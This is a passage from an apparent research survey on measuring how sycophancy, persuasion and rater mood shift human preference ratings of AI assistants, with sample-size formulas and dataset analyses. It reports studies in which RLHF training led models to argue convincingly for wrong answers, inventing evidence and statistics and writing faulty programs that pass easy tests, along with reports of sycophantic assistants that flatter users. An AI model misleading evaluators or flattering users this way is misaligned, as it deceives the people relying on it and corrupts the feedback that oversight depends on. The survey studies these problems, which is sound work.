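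The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear objections. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was +21.8% with these users and +13.4% with receptive ones. For invalid claims from receptive users, it was −3.5%, so these users may have welcomed a correction. The stakes of the claim had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

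### Why a gap is not a causal effect

A gap shows that preferred responses tend to be more agreeable, but raters may have preferred them for another reason. Suppose a user correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. A weak model disputes this, while a strong one confirms it and explains why. The user votes for the strong model because its answer is better, which adds to the gap.

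This could produce the whole effect. Imagine that raters don't care about agreement at all and choose the better-written response 90% of the time. If the better-written response is also the more agreeable one in 60% of the pairs that differ, the more agreeable response will win

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58%

of the time, almost exactly the win rate in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The problem may be worse in Chatbot Arena because the two responses usually come from different models, which can differ in both quality and agreeableness.

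The gap can also understate how much people like agreement if flattering responses tend to be vague and raters reject them for that reason.

The regression by Sharma and colleagues reduces this problem by comparing responses that are alike on the other features, but it can't adjust for anything GPT-4 didn't label or for GPT-4's labeling mistakes. The effect of at most 6 points is compatible with the raw win rate of 58.8% in the same dataset, because other features would explain some of that rate's margin over 50%.

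The datasets also differ in their conversations and in who rated the responses and why. Voters in Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, so an answer can confirm something they believe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's raters, who took part in a study of diverse values, may have approached the task more reflectively. The weak preference in Community Alignment could reflect the raters, the instructions or the responses, and the data can't separate these effects.

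Estimating how agreement affects ratings requires changing whether a response agrees while keeping the rest the same, as the experiment with the rewritten Reddit verdicts tried to do. A similar experiment for preference labels would show people two responses to their own question that differ only in whether they endorse the person's claim.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

In the experiments on confirmation, people already had an opinion about their own behavior. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who don't know the correct answer.

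In one task, a model answered a question about a passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far too long to read in that time, so evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

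The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct verdicts. They judged answers that each model gave before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. The table shows how often they approved a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task | Reward during training | Before | After | Increase |
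|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Passages | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. False approvals rose by about 60% from their starting rates in both tasks. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

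After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more plausible invented evidence, including statistics. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators made at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

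The cause of the increase is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the models to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

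The criticism is more about how the models came to write misleading answers than about how people judged those answers. Evaluators with a financial reason to be accurate approved many more wrong answers from the trained models, which suggests that how a wrong answer is presented can move approval by around 20 points. But the criticism leaves the experiment as weak evidence that ordinary training makes answers more misleading. The experiment also didn't record what evaluators thought before they read the model's answer, so it can't show how many changed their minds.

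Sharma and colleagues had earlier tested persuasion without training a new model. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to each, one that argued for the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so a vote for the false response would usually mean its argument had convinced them.

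People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The false responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 candidates. People would probably choose typical false responses less often.

### Beliefs that change later ratings

For carry-over to occur, the assistant must change a belief, and the new belief must then affect how the user rates other responses. There is good evidence for the first step. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also changed how sure people were of their views, but were less likely to make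 them switch sides.

Participants in that experiment reported only their beliefs, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured both beliefs and ratings of response quality. In the live conversations, the agreeing assistant left people surer that they had been in the right than the critical assistant did, by 1.03 points on the 7-point scale. People who have become surer they were right will also find a supportive answer more accurate. Because they rated the conversation after it ended, the quality difference of 0.46 points may include some of this persuasion. Nobody in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rated a later response on another subject.

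The closest evidence on later ratings comes from a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed a personal topic with it 12 times and rated each conversation. If early conversations had changed people in a way that made them like later ones more, ratings should have risen from session to session, and faster with the sycophantic assistant.

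People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, and this rating rose faster for the sycophantic one. The assistant had no memory of earlier sessions, so the rise didn't come from it learning about them. Other measures, such as how good people felt after a conversation, stayed level or fell slightly. Conversations with the sycophantic assistant seemed more helpful than those with the neutral one, but that difference didn't grow over time.

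Even the rise in feeling understood is weak evidence of carry-over. Each person talked to the same kind of assistant throughout, so they may have become used to its style or better at explaining themselves. The researchers also didn't track whether particular beliefs changed.

The same experiment suggests that carry-over could lower some ratings. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The researchers' analysis suggests that people judged friends and family less favorably after comparing them with an assistant that seemed nearly as understanding. They might also rate a plainer AI assistant lower after such a comparison.

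These studies lack a set of later responses that is the same for everyone. An experiment could randomly assign people to a conversation that argues for a claim or to one on an unrelated subject. A few days later, everyone would compare the same pairs of responses from a different assistant, some related to the claim and some not. A shift only on the related pairs would suggest that the changed belief caused it, while a shift toward one kind of response on all pairs would suggest that the first conversation had changed people's tastes more broadly.

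Until someone measures carry-over directly, a rough estimate has to multiply its parts:

change in the share choosing a response = share of users persuaded × share of later comparisons that involve the belief × change in a persuaded user's choice

Suppose an assistant persuades 5% of its users of some claim, and 2% of their later comparisons are between a response that supports the claim and one that opposes it. Suppose people choose the response that matches their belief 59% of the time, roughly the win rate in HH-RLHF. Persuading a user then raises the chance that they choose the supporting response from 41% to 59%. Across all comparisons, the change is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.00018, or about 2 choices in 10,000. Among comparisons that involve the claim, it is 0.9 percentage points, which is 50 times as large. An analyst who knows which belief to look for would therefore be much more likely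 to find the shift than one who examines all ratings together.

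## How many independent ratings reveal a shift of a given size

It takes about 26,000 independent preference labels to show reliably that 51% of raters, rather than 50%, prefer one kind of response. Detecting a difference of one percentage point between two groups of users takes about 105,000 labels. In either case, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels. If every rating were independent, researchers could detect shifts of roughly one or two percentage points with the main public datasets, and a service that handles a billion messages could detect shifts of about a tenth of a point.

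### Why disagreement doesn't set the limit

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on 37% of the HH-RLHF pairs that both judged. That figure describes how unpredictable a single label is. A shift is a change in the average of many labels, which is much more predictable, so shifts smaller than 37 points can still be detected in such data.

With enough ratings, a small shift can be detected even if raters often disagree. Two tosses of a fair coin disagree half the time, which is more often than two raters usually do, yet 100,000 tosses are easily enough to identify a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. That coin will land heads about 51,000 times. A fair coin would average 50,000 heads with a standard deviation of about 160, so 51,000 is more than six standard deviations above the average.

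The quirks of individual raters similarly push labels in both directions and mostly cancel. If a share p of raters choose response A, the typical error in estimating p from n independent labels is

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n), which is at most 0.5/√n

This is up to 5 percentage points with 100 labels, half a point with 10,000, and a twentieth of a point with a million.

### Labels needed to detect a preference

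Suppose an analyst wants to know whether raters prefer the more agreeable of two responses. The true share who choose it is 50% plus a preference margin δ. By convention, the analyst accepts a 5% chance of reporting a preference when there is none. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real preference, and 90% is a common target.

1. If raters had no preference, the observed share would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. It would be more than 1.96 standard errors from 50% only 5% of the time, so the analyst uses that distance as the threshold.
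2. If there is a preference, the observed share varies around 50% + δ with almost the same standard error. It passes the threshold 90% of the time if the true share lies 1.28 standard errors beyond it.
3. The margin must therefore be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors, so δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n.

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

With 80% power the constant is 1.96, which saves a quarter of the labels.

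*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends this formula for planning comparisons between AI models. In Lee's worked example, 56% of the first 50 votes favor one model, a margin of 0.06 over an even split, so a reliable test would take about 731 votes. Comparisons on Chatbot Arena typically have at most 500, so failing to find a difference there wouldn't show that the models are equally good.

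However, the 50 votes are too few to base a budget on. Their standard error is 7 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. A share of 70% would take only 66 votes to detect, while a share of 51% would take 26,300. A safer approach is to decide in advance what size of shift would matter and plan for that.

Ties increase the number of votes needed because the formula counts only decisive votes. Among the closest Arena comparisons, Lee found a median tie rate of 21%. At that rate, getting 731 decisive votes would take about 930 votes in total.

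### Comparing two groups

The formula above applies when the analyst knows that the share would be 50% without any preference. To measure a rating shift, the analyst usually has to estimate the unshifted share as well, by comparing users whom the assistant influenced with users whom it didn't. Both estimates contain noise, so the variance of the difference is twice as large for groups of the same size. For a difference of Δ between two shares near 50%, each group needs

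n ≈ 5.25/Δ²

| Margin or difference | One group compared with 50% | Each of two groups | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points (0.06) | 731 | 1,460 | 2,900 |
| 3 points (0.03) | 2,900 | 5,800 | 11,700 |
| 1 point (0.01) | 26,300 | 52,500 | 105,000 |
| Half a point (0.005) | 105,200 | 210,000 | 420,000 |

For shares far from 50%, each group needs 21 × p(1−p)/Δ² ratings, where p is the share of thumbs-up ratings and Δ is the change to detect, both written as decimals. If 90% of ratings are thumbs-up, detecting a one-point change takes about 19,000 ratings per group, compared with 52,500 at 50%.

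For numerical scores, let d be the shift in standard deviations of a single score. Each group then needs

n ≈ 21/d²

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes 2,100 scores per group, and a shift of 0.01 takes 210,000.

### Where disagreement matters

Disagreement affects these numbers in two ways. First, noise weakens the link between a change of opinion and a change of choice. In the bakery example, response A led by 6 points on average, and persuasion cut its lead to 3. The noise had a variance of 50, which is a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the noise in a large population follows a bell curve, 80% of raters would choose A before the persuasion and 66% afterward. Detecting this drop of 14 percentage points takes about 210 labels per group.

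If the standard deviation of the noise were twice as large, the shares would be 66% and 58%. The same persuasion would cause a drop of only 8 points, and detecting it would take about 760 labels per group. An analyst who starts with a shift measured in percentage points doesn't need to adjust for this effect, because the percentages come from the noisy raters' choices and already include it.

The other effect is on the variance of the labels. The formula 5.25/Δ² assumes that the analyst pools all labels and ignores which pair of responses each one concerns. If both groups instead judge the same pairs and the analyst compares the groups within each pair, differences in quality between pairs cancel and only the variance within pairs remains. That variance is (1 − a)/2 when raters agree with probability a, so each group needs about 10.5 × (1 − a)/Δ² labels.

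| Analysis | 2-point shift | 1-point shift | Half-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools all pairs | 13,100 | 52,500 | 210,000 |
| Compares within pairs, 63% agreement | 9,700 | 38,900 | 155,000 |
| Compares within pairs, 81% agreement | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

The number of labels needed per group depends much more on the size of the shift than on the quality of the raters. Raising rater agreement from 63% to 81% would be a big achievement for a developer, but it would only about halve the number of labels needed. That number quadruples when the shift is half as large.

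The reduction in ratings needed may also be smaller in practice. A developer can raise agreement by dropping disputed pairs, as Nvidia did for its HelpSteer datasets. But a small change in raters' mood or beliefs is most likely to reverse a label when opinion is evenly split, so dropping those pairs would reduce both the variance and the measured shift.

Research on machine translation shows that removing all rater disagreement would gain little. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied scores from 0 to 100 that people gave to translations. They separated the variance due to translation quality from the noise due to raters, then considered a perfect annotator who always gives a translation the average score that people would give it. About 300 judgments from this annotator would be as informative as 600 from ordinary people.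 Even so, detecting a one-point difference between two translation systems with 95% power would take at least 10,000 perfect judgments, because each system translates some sentences better than others.

An analyst looking for a rating shift can have influenced and uninfluenced users rate exactly the same responses, so all the variation in quality cancels. This isn't possible when comparing two translation systems, because they necessarily produce different texts.

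Extra judgments of the same items are less useful than judgments of new ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates that, in an example where two AI models answer the same questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Ten times as many independent questions would have reduced it to about 4.2%. The extra answers average out the randomness in each model's answers, but one model is still better on some questions and worse on others.

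### Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

Lee asked whether a better test or a better choice of prompts could avoid the need for so many judgments. The theory uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence one judgment provides, on average, that the true split isn't even. For a margin of δ, this is about 2δ². Evidence from independent judgments adds up to a total K, and for any test,

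chance of a false alarm + chance of a miss ≥ ½ × e^(−K)

With a margin δ of 0.06, each judgment contributes about 0.0072 to the total evidence. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% and the miss rate at 10% requires total evidence of at least 1.2, or about 167 judgments. The usual test needs 731, so this lower bound isn't tight. But the evidence per judgment is proportional to δ², so even the best possible test would need about four times as many judgments to detect a margin half as large.

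Lee also proves that a test can come close to this limit, but it requires the margin on each prompt in advance. Without the margins, opposite preferences can cancel out. If raters prefer model A on questions about cooking and model B on questions about law, the overall split may be exactly even. A rating shift could cancel in the same way if a new belief made some responses more popular and others less popular.

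Choosing prompts carefully helps only if the preference is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. Lee's two-stage method collects a few judgments on every kind, then collects the rest on the kinds with the largest margins. When Lee replayed existing votes, the method didn't help on Chatbot Arena, where differences were spread over many topics. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of curated prompts, it raised average power only from 6.7% to 8.1%, although one comparison gained 17.5 percentage points.

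To see how often real comparisons are too close to settle, Lee examined the 34 pairs of models in the Arena data that had at least 200 decisive votes. In six of them (17.6%), the margin was at most 0.10, meaning that the leading model won no more than 60% of the decisive votes. The median margin among the six was 0.072, which takes about 506 votes to detect, while a margin of 0.10 takes 263. With so few pairs, the true proportion of close contests could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%.

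The median margin across all 34 Arena pairs was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. This doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most comparisons have small margins that require far more judgments than researchers usually collect. Lee attributes the large median to selection, because comparisons with a clear winner tended to attract more votes.

Lee concludes that curated prompts make differences between models easier to detect. For the same pair of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, which uses curated prompts. When Lee drew the same number of votes from each source, MT-Bench separated the models more clearly, but its median margin was slightly smaller than Arena's (0.285 compared with 0.321), and 3 of its 15 pairs had margins of at most 0.10.

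The study found close contests in other kinds of data too. The margin was at most 0.10 in 14% of comparisons between AI-generated images and in 41% of comparisons between coding models. These figures are less reliable because they include comparisons with as few as 10 votes. If opinion were exactly even, 10 votes would still produce an apparent margin above 0.10 about a third of the time.

### Experience with small differences

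*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that the most common design for human rating studies of language software had too little power to detect small differences between models. It also warns that low power makes exaggerated findings more likely. When a test can barely detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance are mostly those that chance has inflated.

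In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analyzed Microsoft's records of 4,004 comparisons between translation systems, with about 600 judgments per system on a 100-point scale. For English to French, only 30 of 183 comparisons were significant. The median difference between systems was 1.2 points, but the researchers estimated that the smallest reliably detectable difference was 3.8 points. Across the ten most common language pairs, that threshold ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points.

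These thresholds are probably too optimistic. They come from sorting comparisons by the observed difference, which is partly due to chance, so the method finds roughly the smallest observed difference that counts as significant. A true difference has to be about 1.8 times that size for a test to detect it 95% of the time.

In other translation data that Wei and colleagues examined, individual scores had standard deviations of 26 to 29 points. By the formula above, detecting a one-point difference would take 14,000 to 18,000 judgments per system. Using automatic scores to reduce the noise would save only about a sixth of the judgments. Checking the results at planned intervals and stopping early when the answer was clear could save 18% without losing statistical power.

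### How much feedback users leave

Deployed assistants have far more conversations than any public dataset contains, but users rate few of them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. In about 36,000 turns, the developers left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, which is 0.6% of turns and covers about 2% of conversations.

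Nam and colleagues propose estimating satisfaction from users' next messages, such as "Thanks, that fixed the build error". Software found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many turns as had a thumbs rating, but it matched human judgments only 75% of the time. If a quarter of the labels were reversed, any shift would look half as large and take four times as many labels to detect. The 13-fold increase in data would then be worth only about a threefold increase in accurate ratings.

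In a randomized test at Meta, Han and colleagues assigned users to one of three versions of a chatbot, with a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in how heavily their training rewarded responses likely to attract heart reactions. The baseline version, which had no such reward, received hearts on 0.10% of prompts. A moderate reward raised this rate by 9.7% and a heavier one by 28%. A million prompts per version therefore produced only about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts.

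Both increases were statistically significant, but the smaller one was only just so (p = 0.034). With a million prompts per group, the smallest increase the test could detect with 90% power was about 15%. If the true increase was 9.7%, an identical experiment would miss it 44% of the time. Detecting an increase of 10% reliably would take more than two million prompts per group.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of ratings, sampling over 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI system flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over personal judgments or decisions to Claude. Flagged conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than the overall average.

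Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude also got higher ratings than average. This fits the idea that persuasion raises ratings, but users weren't randomly assigned to these conversations, and people who write that the assistant has opened their eyes may be people who often give a thumbs-up anyway. Ratings were much lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, often because they had come to regret it.

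### What existing datasets could reveal

The minimum detectable shift is the smallest shift that a dataset of a given size would reveal with a stated power. To calculate it for real datasets, suppose that half of the ratings come from users whom an assistant influenced and half from users whom it didn't. With N independent ratings in total, a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, the minimum detectable shift is

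- 3.24/√N for shares near 50%, and
- 6.48/√N standard deviations for numerical scores.

The sizes of the datasets are as follows:

- PRISM contains 68,371 scored responses from 8,011 conversations, according to Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.
- HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs. Wang and colleagues combined three ratings into one overall preference for each pair, so the calculation counts one label per pair.
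- HH-RLHF had about 162,000 comparisons when Anthropic described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. About 118,000 concerned helpfulness and 44,000 harmfulness.

The last row of the table describes a hypothetical service with a billion messages, whose users rate 0.6% of them, the same share as at Google. The last column covers the case where only a tenth of the ratings involve the behavior the analyst is testing, such as praise for a business plan.

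| Data | Ratings | Shift detectable with all ratings | Shift detectable with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google coding assistant, sample | about 200 | 23 points | too few ratings |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 1.6 points | 5.1 points |
| PRISM | 68,371 | 0.025 standard deviations | 0.078 standard deviations |
| HH-RLHF | about 162,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Claude feedback, sample | about 500,000 | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
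| Invented service, a billion messages | 6 million | 0.13 points | 0.42 points |

If PRISM's scores vary about as much as the translation scores, 0.025 standard deviations would be about 0.7 points on its 100-point scale.

These minimums are best cases. They treat every rating as independent, although each PRISM participant gave about 46 on average. Detecting shifts this small would also require a record of which users an assistant had influenced, which the datasets weren't designed to provide. Unequal group sizes also raise the minimum. If 1% of the 500,000 Claude conversations were flagged, the smallest detectable difference between them and the rest would be about 2.3 points, because the precision of the comparison would depend almost entirely on the 5,000 flagged conversations.

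The last column also assumes that the analyst can identify the relevant tenth of the ratings. Using only that tenth makes the minimum detectable shift √10, or about 3.2, times as large. An analyst who can't identify it has to use all the ratings, and the other nine-tenths dilute the effect. In HH-RLHF, the overall average would then have to move by 0.8 points, which would take a shift of 8 points in the affected tenth. By looking only at that tenth, the analyst could detect a shift of 2.5 points.

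### Measured shifts on this scale

The table applies the formulas to measured effects of mood and belief, and to the invented example in which an assistant persuades 5% of its users of a claim.

| Effect | Size | Ratings needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant takes the user's side instead of criticizing them (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.33 standard deviations | 190 |
| Rain on the day of a hotel review (Brandes and Dover) | 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations | 2,100 to 8,400 |
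| Fewer positive posts in a Facebook feed (Kramer and colleagues) | 0.02 standard deviations | 52,500 |
| One standard deviation more sunshine (Feddersen and colleagues) | 0.008 standard deviations | 328,000 |
| Persuasion example, only comparisons that involve the claim | 0.9 points | 65,000 |
| Persuasion example, all comparisons | 0.018 points | 162 million |

The first effect is easy to detect. Cheng and colleagues had about 400 people in each group, roughly twice as many as they needed. But they measured ratings of the same conversation, and any carry-over to ratings of later, unrelated responses would probably be smaller.

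The preference for agreement in existing datasets is also large enough to detect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 58.8% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and 52.5% in Community Alignment. Distinguishing these rates from an even split takes about 340 such comparisons for HH-RLHF and about 4,200 for Community Alignment. Both datasets have more than that, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result if the comparisons are independent.

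The effects of mood are harder to find. With a dataset the size of PRISM, divided into two groups of about 34,000 ratings, researchers could detect an effect as large as that of rain on hotel reviews. They would have about a 74% chance of detecting one as small as the Facebook effect, which was on the words people used rather than on ratings, but would probably miss one as small as the effect of sunshine. If an assistant improved the mood of only one user in ten, the average effect would be a tenth as large, and detecting it would take 100 times as many ratings. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations on those users would take 210,000 ratings per group to detect, about as many as a one-point shift when only a quarter of the labels are relevant.

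For the persuasion example, suppose the invented service's six million ratings were comparisons, with three million in each group. Detecting a shift of 0.018 points across all of them would take 162 million per group, far more than the service has. But 2% of the comparisons involve the claim, which gives 60,000 per group, slightly fewer than the 65,000 needed to detect the 0.9-point shift among them.

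## When more ratings do not settle the question

Collecting more ratings makes an average more precise only if the new ratings are at least partly independent of the old ones. It also doesn't remove an error that pushes most ratings in the same direction. A thousand raters who share working conditions could provide as little information as 48 independent ones, and a million thumbs-up ratings can be misleading if an assistant's behavior affects who leaves a rating. An experiment with a few thousand users can therefore give better evidence about a small shift than a far larger collection of existing ratings.

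### The design effect

Ratings are dependent when they have something in common besides the responses. One person may give many ratings, or many raters may work for the same contractor in the same week. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If each cluster contains n ratings, dependence multiplies the variance of the overall average by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here ρ is an intraclass correlation, but it measures the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters, not items. If ρ is 0, ratings from the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all ratings in a cluster are identical, so each cluster counts as a single rating. The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by the design effect.

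*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example with 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, one label per rater and a within-cluster correlation (ρ) of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. For a share near 50%, the margin of error grows from 3 percentage points to 14.

Adding people to the same clusters barely helps. A cluster of any size counts as at most 1/ρ independent ratings, which is 10 here. Five contractors with 100,000 raters between them would still provide the equivalent of fewer than 50 independent ratings. Fifty clusters of 20 people would provide the equivalent of 345, with no more raters than in the original example.

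Nobody has directly measured ρ for preference annotation, so the 48 is only an illustration. With a ρ of 0.01, the same 1,000 raters would count as 334. Lee shows that even a tiny correlation matters in a large cluster. Detecting a preference margin of 5 points takes 1,051 independent votes, but votes from a single cluster with a ρ of 0.001 never count as more than 1,000 independent votes, however many are collected.

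Lee also checked whether votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena were correlated and found a negligible effect. But over 99.9% of the prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so the check relied on very few repeated prompts. The check also doesn't rule out correlation between votes by the same person.

The same formula applies to repeated ratings by one judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models rate each item ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

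Dependence would also make small shifts harder to detect in the PRISM dataset, whose participants gave about 46 scores each. If the correlation ρ between scores from the same person were 0.1, the design effect would be 5.5, and the 68,371 scores would be equivalent to about 12,400 independent ones. The minimum detectable shift between two groups of participants would rise from 0.025 to 0.058 standard deviations.

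### How small panels produce false findings

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three people rate emoji summaries that eight AI models wrote for 290 Bangla sentences, which gave 6,960 ratings. A conventional analysis found very strong evidence that the models differed (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but that result describes the tastes of these three people. When the researchers treated the three as a sample from a larger population of possible raters, the evidence disappeared (p = 0.76). The raters had different favorites, and leaving out either of two of them changed which model came first.

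The researchers calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 annotators, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be too few, because the calculation seems to treat the spread in the models' average scores as real, and the annotators' conflicting tastes could produce a spread that large by chance.

In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good, so any difference a test reported was false. A correct test would report a difference 5% of the time. Standard tests did so about 40% of the time when three simulated annotators judged all 100 documents, and still about 8% of the time when 60 annotators each judged only some of the documents.

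Accounting for raters also increases the number of ratings a study needs. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, ran simulations based on a dataset in which the same people rated batches of 20 social media comments. When the simulations kept each batch together, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. The researchers tried only a few sample sizes, so the size of the increase is approximate. Analysts can account for raters only if the dataset shows which ratings came from the same person, and the researchers note that standard evaluations often lack this information.

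### The small gap in Community Alignment

In Community Alignment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a 1.5-point gap in favor of agreeable responses, one of the smallest effects in existing preference data. The gap comes from 32,891 pairs but only 10,964 choices. Each choice produced three pairs with the same winner, so the pairs aren't independent, and this dependence makes a considerable difference to the result.

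To test the gap, score a pair +1 if the preferred response was more agreeable (15.8% of pairs), −1 if it was less agreeable (14.3%) and 0 for a tie. The average is 0.015, and the standard deviation is √(0.158 + 0.143 − 0.015²), or about 0.55. The test statistic is

z = average / (standard deviation / √N)

The value of z is 5.0 with N = 32,891 and 2.9 with N = 10,964. Both exceed the usual threshold of 1.96, but the first is much stronger evidence of a gap. If there were no real gap, chance would produce a z of 5.0 or more in either direction less than once in a million studies, and a z of 2.9 or more about once in 240.

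Using the number of choices is a rough correction. It treats the three pairs from each choice as completely redundant, which probably overcorrects, but it ignores other kinds of dependence. Each rater could make many choices, and Zhang and colleagues gave some prompts to ten or more people. If the 10,964 choices were spread evenly over the dataset's 3,603 raters, each rater would have made about three. Dependence within raters would then bring z below 1.96 only if ρ were above about 0.56, which seems unlikely.

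The main grader was Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The same test gives quite different results for the other two AI graders and for the English part of the data.

| Grader and data | Gap | Pairs | z, counting pairs | z, counting choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grader, all languages | +1.5% | 32,891 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Main grader, English only | +0.7% | 9,432 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +1.5% | 13,865 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
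| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.4% | 14,857 | 7.8 | 4.5 |

The last column assumes three pairs per choice throughout. The lower values for English and for Claude 4.5 Sonnet partly reflect smaller samples, so they don't show that the gap is absent. But they make it hard to be confident about a preference this weak.

### A shift that raters share

Dependence makes a shift harder to measure, but it doesn't make the shift smaller. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains why with a simple model. Suppose that a fraction f of labels come from raters in an altered state, such as sustained stress, and that this state changes their probability of choosing response A by δ. (In this model, δ is a change in probability, not the preference margin.) If the usual probability is p₀, the overall probability is

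(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

If 20% of labels come from stressed raters and stress raises the probability of choosing A by 15 points, the overall share of labels favoring A rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Unlike occasion noise, stress in this model always shifts choices toward A, so averaging a million labels does not remove the 3-point increase, even if every rater works independently.

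More labels would show that the share is 53%, but not that it would have been 50% without the stress. Checking rater agreement wouldn't help either, because raters who shift together still agree. A developer who tests a reward model on new labels from the same stressed workforce would also miss the problem.

The paper is about paid annotators, particularly those who see disturbing material, but the arithmetic is the same for a mood or belief that an assistant causes in its users. Its hypothesis that strained annotators favor validating responses leads to five predictions:

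- Annotators' preference for validating responses grows as they see more distressing content.
- Models trained on affected labels show this style mostly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and little on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different working conditions, differ most on prompts about trauma.
- When a user is distressed, affected models offer more validation relative to advice or referrals.
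- When a request is on the borderline between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models tend to offer support.

Only growth in annotators' preferences would be direct evidence about raters, and testing for it requires companies' private data. The other evidence concerns what models write, which could also reflect a company's deliberate choice of style.

The proposed pilot study would compare three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. The measures of the responses must first be reliable, with a kappa above 0.6 for categorical measures or an ICC above 0.7 for numerical ones. The difference in style between responses to distress-related and neutral prompts must then vary between versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations. That threshold applies to the models' writing, so it doesn't establish how large a shift in ratings must be for the audit to detect it.

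The paper reports no results, and its values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative. The paper acknowledges that the pilot could show whether the measures work but not whether stress affects raters. GPT-4o, not human annotators, provided the preference ratings for new comparisons used to train the model.

### Who rates, and what else differs

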